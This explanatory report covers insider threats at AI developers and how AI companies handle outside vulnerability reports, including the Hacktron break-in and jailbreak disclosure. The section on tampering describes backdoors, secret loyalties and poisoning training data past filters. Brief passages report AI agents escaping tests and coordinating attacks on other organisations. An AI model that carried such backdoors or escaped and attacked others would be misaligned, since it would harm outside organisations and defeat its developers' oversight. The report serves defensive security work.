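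Once hired, people should get only the access their job requires. An engineer who builds the payment page doesn't need to read research on new training methods. Limiting access helps against every kind of insider because it reduces what any one person can steal, break or lose. But the company has to maintain the limits, because people change teams and keep their old permissions, and after a few years an engineer may be able to open almost anything. Limiting access also can't protect the weights from the few people whose job is to handle them.

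For those people, the company can require two approvals for the most dangerous actions, such as copying weights, changing training data or switching off a log. One employee states what they want to do and why. A colleague who understands the work checks the request, and if they approve it, the system allows only that action, for a limited time. An insider then needs an accomplice to misuse this access, as does an outsider who has stolen one password.

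Two-person approval can still fail if the two people conspire. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes an indictment accusing three engineers of conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other companies. The charges are unproven, but they are a good reason to choose approvers from different teams. A more ordinary weakness is that someone who receives 50 requests a day will soon get bored and approve them without reading them, so the rule works best when it covers few actions.

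The company also records who did what, in logs that the people being watched can't alter undetected. One method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If an administrator edits an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The administrator could recalculate all the later codes, so the company regularly sends the latest code to a separate system that this administrator can't change. The log makes it much harder for a thief to deny what happened, but it doesn't prevent the theft or record an employee photographing a screen.

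Software can then search the logs for unusual behaviour, such as an engineer who suddenly downloads thousands of documents from another team. Thieves are rare, so most alerts will be false, as with filters for malicious requests. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, two of whom are stealing, and its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest employees each month. It will flag about 40 honest people and, on average, 1.8 thieves. An alert therefore justifies further investigation, but a company that treats it as proof will mostly punish innocent people. The software may also never flag a thief who copies only a few pages a day.

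When someone leaves, the company should close their accounts, cancel their badge and security keys, collect their devices and change any shared passwords they knew. It should also review what they downloaded in their last few weeks, because people who plan to take something often do so before they resign. These steps can't recover a copy that has already been taken or remove a researcher's knowledge of a training method. For contractors, these steps work only if their employer reports departures promptly.

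### The theft at Google

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, the department said he had taken more than 500 confidential files and had been secretly working for companies based in China.

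According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. Software that detects copying of the original files could miss this, since the files themselves never moved. The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work. A badge record proves only that someone used the badge, so comparing it with where the employee logged in would have been a better check.

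In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned part of the conviction, acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and says the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

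Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

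If a clumsy theft can continue for about a year at a company as experienced as Google, a careful one could last longer. The thief's sentence also weakens the argument that fear of prison will keep insiders honest, because someone who expects to found a valuable company with stolen technology might risk a year in jail.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI dated the recorder's installation to about 28 September and found that its contents were encrypted. Alfozan was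 not authorized to enter the room, where leaders often discussed unpublished research and product plans.

Alfozan is charged with using a device, or trying to use one, to intercept conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has not been convicted, and the prosecutors' account below is an allegation.

The room had no camera when someone planted the recorder, but other cameras showed Alfozan nearby about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera there, and it filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television, ABC News reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). According to the complaint, he also used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and left a bag containing a second recorder in another room. According to a later court filing, he had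 also used an AI tool for employees to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI's rule about who could use the room did not physically keep Alfozan out, and its internal tools gave a junior person outside those meetings a good picture of when and where they would happen. A spy needs calendars, which seem harmless next to model weights, to decide where to leave a microphone. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped, because a recorder can be carried out in a pocket. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

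It is much less clear whether he was working for anyone. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had booked a family trip for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) also reports that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was weeks away from a citizenship interview.

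Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail, then granted bail on 24 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government. Alfozan is putting up half of the $1 million bond, and three friends are guaranteeing the rest (AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors objected that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation had finished.

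### The contractor route to Mythos Preview

The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly got in through an outside contractor's access on the day Anthropic began the model's restricted release. Anthropic could still cut them off, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen the model's weights, but they had defeated the purpose of the restriction within hours.

A developer can vet an organisation thoroughly and still know little about the people who log in on its behalf. Each contractor account should belong to one named person, work only on approved devices and expire when the job ends. The developer should also get an alert if an account is active in two places at once. These measures help whether a contractor shares their access or loses control of it. They also make contractors' work more awkward, so a company in a hurry to launch may be tempted to delay them.

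### Staff warnings at OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the recorder, some former employees said they were not surprised. Reuters spoke to five people familiar with the company's security practices for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which AsiaOne published on 4 November. They said staff had been warning top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

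Their main complaint was that everyone could read too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The code was so large and complicated that a spy might once have struggled to find anything useful in it, but AI agents can now search all of it.

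Safeguards against insiders also help against outsiders, since a stolen staff account can read whatever its owner can. In *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, Plumb (2026) describes how friendly hackers reached OpenAI's monorepo through employees' accounts, which were connected to a coding agent. Companies that want the convenience of a monorepo can at least set an agent's read and write permissions separately.

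OpenAI replied that it had restricted access to sensitive research and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain model weights or critical details of its models. The reply answers the most alarming version of the complaint, but it doesn't show that the people who complained in 2022 were wrong about the company at the time.

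In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside group, Cathedral Systems, would join a security sprint (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026).

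Other warnings concerned the tests that later went wrong. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees may not have predicted the exact failure, but they had identified the right area, and such warnings don't help if executives dismiss them.

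### Hiring from intelligence agencies

Companies are also hiring former counterintelligence staff. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

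Companies are also changing their offices to restrict access. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off some areas, and it separates public meeting rooms from private ones. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach people, which few software engineers do. They also come from organisations where everyone accepted searches, background checks and secrecy as part of the job. Most AI researchers did not accept such conditions when they took their jobs, and many could easily find work elsewhere. Hiring these officers shows that the companies take spying seriously, but there is little public evidence yet about whether the officers' work has prevented any.

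### Tampering with a model from inside

An insider who tampers with a model could do more damage than one who steals it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else. Ordinary sabotage tends to show up when the developer tests the model's abilities, but subversion can leave the test scores unchanged.

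The simpler form of subversion is a backdoor. A coding model might write flawed programs only for one government agency, whose code it recognises by the names the programmers use. A more ambitious attacker would want a model with a secret loyalty, which looks for chances to advance one person's interests in any situation, without waiting for a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models could not yet scheme in this way but might soon be able to. The agents that coordinated an attack on Hugging Face in July had no secret loyalty, but they showed much of the initiative it would require.

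Insiders have an advantage in poisoning a model's training data. Pre-training uses huge amounts of public text, which anyone can try to poison by publishing something and hoping the developer collects it. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this to DeepSeek's R1 by placing text in public code repositories. But post-training mostly uses private data, and an insider can read the filters that check this data, write examples that pass them and add the examples directly.

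The attacker may not need many. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. If those 250 were hidden among 10 million documents, a reviewer who read a random 10,000 would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one:

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.22

Even a reviewer who came across poisoned data would have to recognise it. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Other researchers have created backdoors in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data, because the model infers both from related examples. Reading the data is useful, but it can't be the only defence.

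| Where the insider tampers | Control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Approval by two people; records of who added each item and where it came from; filters | Harmful examples that look innocent to both reviewers |
| Weights of a saved checkpoint | Comparison with earlier checkpoints and their recorded error rates | Changes that leave the error rate almost the same |
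| Replacement of the whole model | A digital signature on each approved checkpoint | Tampering that happened before anyone signed |
| Behaviour of the finished model | Tests with many prompts; examination of the model's internal activity | A trigger that no tester thought of |
| Behaviour in use | Monitors that block suspicious actions | Harm that looks like ordinary work |

When the developer approves a checkpoint, a program calculates a short fingerprint from all its weights and signs it with a secret key. Before a server loads the model, it calculates the fingerprint again and checks that the signature matches. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. To get a different model accepted, an insider would need the key, control of the program that checks the signature, or a way to tamper with the model before it is signed. Different people should therefore control the training data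 and the signing key.

Executives are harder to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a chief executive could be tempted to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty, and could override security rules or present unusual access as a business need. Requiring a second approval gives little protection if both approvers depend on the same executive for their jobs. The board could require approval from someone the executive can't dismiss, and could have outsiders inspect the logs. Junior engineers who work on training are also well placed to tamper with a model, and they attract less attention than an executive.

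### AI agents as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI agent fits the definition of an insider if it has authorised access and can use it to cause harm, whether through misaligned goals or a mistake. They write mainly about government agencies, but AI developers also give agents access to code and research. Some of the usual safeguards, such as reference checks and the threat of prison, don't work on a model. A company can still limit an agent's permissions, log its actions, require a person's approval and cut off its access immediately. It can also test copies of the agent with thousands of staged temptations, which it could never do with an employee, although the agent may recognise the tests.

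### What tighter security costs

Most of these controls slow people down. Researchers who could once read every team's results now have to ask for them, and may never learn that a colleague has already solved the problem they are working on. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. The two approvals that protect a checkpoint also delay urgent repairs at night. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests asking staff what they need before designing the restrictions, since people who find a rule unworkable will look for ways around it.

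Keeping people away from important work because of their national origin would be unfair to almost all of them, and US law restricts employers from discriminating on that basis. It would also be poor security. Public cases have involved alleged links to China, Saudi Arabia and Iran, but Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, were both American.

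A foreign government may well pressure an employee whose relatives live under its control, so a company can't ignore such ties altogether. But it can ask everyone the same questions about outside jobs, payments and contacts, and offer confidential help to anyone who comes under pressure. An employee who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat against their family has a strong reason to keep quiet.

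Monitoring could also silence whistleblowers. Detection software can't easily distinguish an employee who collects documents for a regulator from one who collects them for a rival. Even if nobody is falsely accused, employees who think the company reads their messages may decide not to report a danger. A company can reduce this problem by keeping its reporting channel off the monitored systems and forbidding its insider threat team from looking for people who have contacted the authorities. An outsider needs to check that the team follows this rule, because employees can't check it themselves.

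### Protection for people who report dangers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of leading models from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers, or using contracts that stop them from reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

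Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also inform their officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for one executive to suppress a warning.

SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers and all independent contractors. An employee who complained that too many people could read the code would be protected only if they connected the complaint to a catastrophe or a breach of the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for talking to journalists, who aren't on its list of permitted recipients. Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any role who report suspected legal violations, and federal law lets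 people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer to report a suspected crime.

Companies' own policies can go further than the law, but their record is mixed. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. After public criticism, it released former staff from those terms, and later published a policy for raising concerns that includes an anonymous hotline. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

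In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy lets employees and outsiders see what a company has promised, but reports are useful only if someone acts on them. The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about security reached them directly, so the effect of their emails depended on how those executives responded.

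## Receiving and fixing vulnerability reports from outsiders

An outsider who notices a weakness can't just tell a manager, as an employee can, but has to find out whom to tell and then hope the company agrees that the problem is real and doesn't sue. Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a fix, is well established for ordinary software. It works less smoothly for AI models because companies disagree about what counts as a flaw and often can't fully fix one.

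### Three researchers break into OpenAI

In July 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used one of those accounts to reach the company's internal code. The three work for Hacktron, a small security company in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They combined a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, with a weakness in OpenAI's login system.

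Anthropic's Claude did much of the work when researchers hacked OpenAI. In *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, Bradbury (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.8 found a flaw in a forum but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and with its help the researchers had a working attack overnight.

Writing under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, give a timeline of what followed.

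| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles such reports for companies |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, add proof to their report and stop testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
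| 25–28 July | They report the forum flaw to Discourse, which has a fix ready in two days and publishes a warning the day after |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500 |
| 13 September | The researchers publish their account |

They proved they could get in by using the employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's code, so they didn't have to read anything secret.

OpenAI fixed the flaw about 14 hours after the first report, which is fast. But the researchers also contacted friends at OpenAI directly, which most people who find a flaw can't do.

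### Finding somewhere to send a report

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study by Piao, Li and Woods at the University of Edinburgh, looked for reporting channels at 264 companies with substantial AI products. The companies came from product lists published by the research firm Gartner. For each one, the researchers checked the main bug bounty platforms, search engine results and security.txt, a standard file that tells visitors where to report a website's flaws.

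The researchers found no channel for security reports at 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% had a policy for accepting them but did not pay, and 8% gave only a contact address. The researchers may have missed some channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

Only 8% of companies that develop their own models lacked a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Data science platforms did worst, at 68%. Their products may be harder for outsiders to attack than a public chatbot, so the gap may be less serious than it looks.

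A company can also confuse people by having too many channels. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels.

### Deciding whether a problem is in scope

A reporting policy usually lists the products outsiders may test and the problems the company wants to hear about. Piao, Li and Woods collected 168 policies and searched them for AI-related terms. Only 48 companies, or 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI weaknesses. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. As a check, two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

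They then counted how often the policies that mentioned a problem accepted reports about it.

| Problem | Mentions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

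The study's introduction puts hallucination at 17%, but its own counts give 14%. The numbers are so small that if one more company accepted jailbreaks, the share would rise from 27% to 36%. The percentages also leave out every company that doesn't mention the problem. The three that explicitly accept jailbreaks are about 1% of all 264 companies.

Companies are most willing to accept reports of problems that would count as security failures in any software. If a chatbot reveals another customer's records, it hardly matters whether the attacker used a database trick or a cleverly worded request. Companies are least willing to accept reports that show only that the model produced something it shouldn't have.

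The study sorts the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive** companies (46, or 17%) say how to report AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29 simply add AI to their existing rules, and eight direct people to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent** companies (115, or 44%) have a reporting channel but haven't updated their own policies to cover AI.
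- **Restrictive** companies (103, or 39%) have no channel or, in seven cases, explicitly refuse reports about AI.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy and has fixed a prompt injection flaw. But someone deciding whether to spend a week investigating a problem can't count on the company to act.

The study takes its title from Google's explanation that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". A model that writes a convincing fundraising letter for a charity can write one for a fraudster, and Google can't remove the second ability without damaging the first. Google also says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Other companies exclude problems they can't reproduce, that have no measurable effect on security,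 or that they consider normal behaviour for a language model.

These are good reasons not to treat every jailbreak as a software bug, but they don't justify ignoring jailbreaks. Google itself has a separate channel for abuse risks. Harmful content, discrimination and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. Piao, Li and Woods suggest that companies at least track such reports, even if they don't pay for them.

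The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and some have changed. OpenAI was then one of the eight companies with a separate unpaid channel. It now also runs a *Safety Bug Bounty*, which can reward reports of flaws that lead directly to harm and that the company can take specific steps to fix. Jailbreaks that only make a model rude or get it to give information anyone could find with a search engine remain out of scope.

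Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported such disclosure programmes in a 2025 blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*. The Centre advised developers to review their own safeguards and fix any weaknesses before inviting outsiders, to define the scope clearly, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. It also warned that handling the reports takes a lot of work and that a disclosure programme can't replace good basic security.

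Scope caused a disagreement in the Hacktron case too. OpenAI had explicitly excluded the help forum from its programme and said the $6,500 was for the weakness in its own login system, "not the actions against Discourse". The exclusion made sense because Discourse hosted the forum, so it wasn't OpenAI's place to invite people to attack it. But a real attacker would have ignored the exclusion, and researchers who respected it could not have shown how the two flaws worked together.

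### Protecting the people who report

Someone who tests a system without permission may break computer crime laws or the product's terms of use. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith and follow its rules.

In the Edinburgh study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. That is about 54 companies, or roughly one in five of the full sample. Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in other ways. For example, 65% said how soon the company would respond, compared with 31% of the rest.

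How far safe harbour protects researchers depends on its conditions. In a July 2024 copy of its Bugcrowd rules, OpenAI told researchers to use only their own accounts unless it authorised otherwise, and denied safe harbour to anyone who used threats or extortion. If the rule about accounts still applied in July 2026, the Hacktron researchers broke it when they entered an employee's account, several hours after they had first reported the problem. OpenAI paid them anyway, but a more cautious researcher would have stopped at the first report and asked permission to continue. However, a company might underestimate a flaw if researchers stop before demonstrating what an attacker could do with it.

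A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. OpenAI can promise not to sue someone who attacks its login system, but it can't make that promise for Discourse or for a prosecutor. A researcher who tries hundreds of jailbreaks on an AI model also looks just like a malicious user, so the developer's monitoring may automatically close their account even though nobody intended to punish them. Developers can avoid this by registering researchers' accounts before testing starts.

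### Sorting and reproducing reports

Once a report arrives, someone has to triage it, which means deciding whether it describes a real problem and how urgent it is. The usual test is to repeat the finder's steps and see whether the same thing happens. This is harder with a model that gives different answers to the same request. If an attack works 10% of the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time. A useful report therefore includes how many attempts the finder made and how many succeeded.

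A vulnerability report should also identify the exact product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a report about "Claude" could concern many models and versions, with or without extended reasoning, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave other details to an open text box.

People can mistake an AI model's hallucinations for leaked data, a problem that ordinary software doesn't have. On 29 May 2025, requilence (2025) told OpenAI that ChatGPT seemed to have leaked another person's data in response to an audio recording. OpenAI sent an automatic acknowledgement, but no human had replied when requilence followed up on 10 June. On 15 July, 47 days after the report, requilence published a warning. OpenAI then explained that the model had effectively received an empty input and invented the text. requilence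 apologised and noted that many of the supposedly leaked financial figures were suspiciously round.

The finder couldn't easily have known this, but OpenAI could have checked by looking at what its model actually received and searching its records for the supposedly leaked text. An early reply that the text matched no customer's data would probably have prevented a false public alarm.

A company too used to such reports may dismiss a real leak as a hallucination. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other users' information. By this account, OpenAI reopened the report, accepted it at the highest priority level and paid $2,000. OpenAI was still analysing the case and had not approved a public description, so only the researcher's side is available.

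### Floods of reports written by AI

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, which removed one reason to send them.

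The Hacktron case shows that refusing all reports written with AI would be a mistake. OpenAI says in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that it expects its own models to find more flaws in other people's software, and more complex ones that may take longer to fix. So even if the false reports disappeared, maintainers might still get more real ones than they could handle.

Suppose a team gets 100 reports a month, of which 20 are real, and spends an hour on each. If AI tools raise the total to 1,000, of which 40 are real, the team has twice as many real flaws to fix but needs ten times as many hours to find them. Suppose it then requires every report to include a demonstration of the flaw that can be tested automatically. If 95% of the false reports and 10% of the real ones fail this test, the team has 84 reports left to read, and 36 of them are real. It would spend less time on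 triage than it did at first and find more flaws, although it would miss four.

The numbers are invented, but they show why asking for proof is more effective than asking who wrote the report. Two of the nine most active companies in the Edinburgh study address researchers' use of AI. Disclosure of AI use may help a team notice patterns, but people who send false reports carelessly or dishonestly are the least likely to disclose it. A proof requirement has to allow for attacks that work only sometimes, and for people who notice a harmful answer but can't write a program to reproduce it.

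### Fixing the flaw

OpenAI repaired its login system within a day because it could change the system for everyone at once. Discourse fixed its forum software and also isolated image processing from the rest of the system, which should limit the damage from similar flaws. It could update the forums it hosted, but people who ran their own copies had to rebuild them. Developers that publish their models' weights likewise can't update the copies that other people run.

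The forum flaw came from an outside library that Discourse used to handle images. rootxharsh and colleagues found that the library's maintainers had changed the faulty code the year before, but that some of the library's security fixes had never reached the copy Discourse was using. The maintainers hadn't documented the change as a security fix, so people who packaged the library for others had little reason to treat it as urgent.

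The software industry tries to prevent this by giving known vulnerabilities serial numbers, called CVE identifiers, that anyone can look up. OpenAI has a policy for assigning them to flaws in its own products. The system works best when there is a definite faulty version and a repaired one. A jailbreak often has neither, because a variant may still work after the repair. The company should therefore tell the finder what it changed, so the finder can try again.

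### Credit and publication

OpenAI asks people who report a flaw to keep the details confidential until it has a fix or an adequate temporary measure. It promises to keep the report confidential too, except for sharing it with relevant partners, and then to agree on a publication date. Publication gives the finder credit, which can be worth more than the reward to a security company looking for customers. It also lets other companies check whether they have the same problem.

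Three cases from 2026 had similar delays between fix and publication. The dates for the first two come from The Hacker News.

| Finder | Flaw | Fixed by | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Could leak ChatGPT conversations | 20 February | 30 March | 38 days |
| Zenity | Could create a rogue AI agent in a company's account | 8 June | 24 July | 46 days |
| Hacktron | Weakness in the login system | 25 July | 13 September | 50 days |

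These delays gave OpenAI time to check its repairs, but some finders publish before a fix is complete. When the security company Tenable's findings on seven ChatGPT weaknesses became public in November 2025, OpenAI had addressed only some of them. If finders always had to wait, a company could keep a flaw secret by never finishing the repair. Many security researchers set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish anyway.

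When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' products, its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* similarly allows it to inform the public or bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA without the other company's consent. That is reasonable, but OpenAI asks outsiders to show more restraint when they find flaws in its own products.

A finder's published account can also leave gaps. OpenAI had not publicly described its login weakness by 19 September, so most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from Hacktron, which sells security services and benefits from a dramatic story. OpenAI's payment and its statement about the award confirm that the weakness was real. In November, OpenAI began working with Hacktron to test its own connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). OpenAI had also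 raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026).

### Should anyone publish a working jailbreak?

Many people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them privately. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to how hard the proper channels are to find. People disagree about whether posting jailbreaks publicly helps defenders or attackers more.

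Publishing a jailbreak helps defenders because every developer can test its own models against it, including small companies that nobody would have thought to notify. Customers learn that a safeguard is weaker than the developer claimed. Publication also puts pressure on a company that has ignored a private report. Since a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, requiring finders to wait for a complete fix before publishing could silence them permanently.

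Anyone can copy a published jailbreak and use it within seconds, whereas exploiting a software vulnerability often takes skill. The same jailbreak may also work on models from developers who haven't heard of it yet, and on old copies of models with published weights.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can announce which models are affected, what kind of trick works and how often it succeeds, but send the exact wording only to the developers. This gives customers most of the useful information without giving attackers a working prompt. Such care is unnecessary for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear. But if a jailbreak reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon, there is a strong case for never publishing the wording, even after a fix, because a small variation might work on another model.

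### Why one flaw can affect several developers

Different companies often use the same software. After the break-in, the Hacktron researchers spent months tracing the faulty image library and found it in use at Slack and Meta, in GitHub's product for businesses and in several popular tools for building websites.

AI products from different companies can run on the same model. A travel company's chatbot, for example, may use a model from OpenAI or Google, so the travel company may be unable to fix a problem that someone reports to it. Piao, Li and Woods recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell the public whose model they use. Even models that different companies trained separately can have the same weakness, because the companies use similar methods and data.

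Reports rarely reach everyone they concern. Companies don't normally pass them on to competitors, and a promise of confidentiality may prevent them from doing so. Companies' forms also ask for different information and classify problems differently, so a finder can't send the same report to each of them. The Hacktron researchers had to report separately to OpenAI and Discourse, on different platforms, although both flaws were part of one attack.

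In conventional security, coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University take a report from the finder and contact the affected companies. The CERT center and CISA also accept reports about AI, but AI researchers are less likely than software security experts to know about either organization.

### Proposals for a shared system

In March 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed three changes in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The first was a standard report for AI flaws, along with common rules for researchers. Each report would list the system and version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. Triage would be faster, and whoever found the flaw could send the same report to several companies.

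The second proposal was for developers to accept reports of a wide range of flaws and offer safe harbour to the people who submit them. This would help researchers who find flaws that don't fit the usual definition of a security vulnerability, such as a model giving worse medical advice to one group of patients. But developers would also receive more reports they can't act on, and would need more staff to handle them.

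The third was a centre to coordinate disclosure, which would pass each report to the developers and other organisations it affects. That would relieve finders of a job that few can do well. But a centre that stored working jailbreaks for every major model would be an attractive target for thieves. Developers might also hesitate to share a weakness if they thought a rival or regulator would hear about it before they had a fix. The centre would need strong security and clear rules about who sees a report and when.

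### FLARE-AI

In 2026, Longpre and another group of colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an attempt to build part of this system. Before designing it, they compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, government and security coordinators, and public incident databases. The number of questions ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one from MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. Three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way.

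Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including AI developers, bug bounty platforms, universities and incident databases. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. People who send reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to act on.

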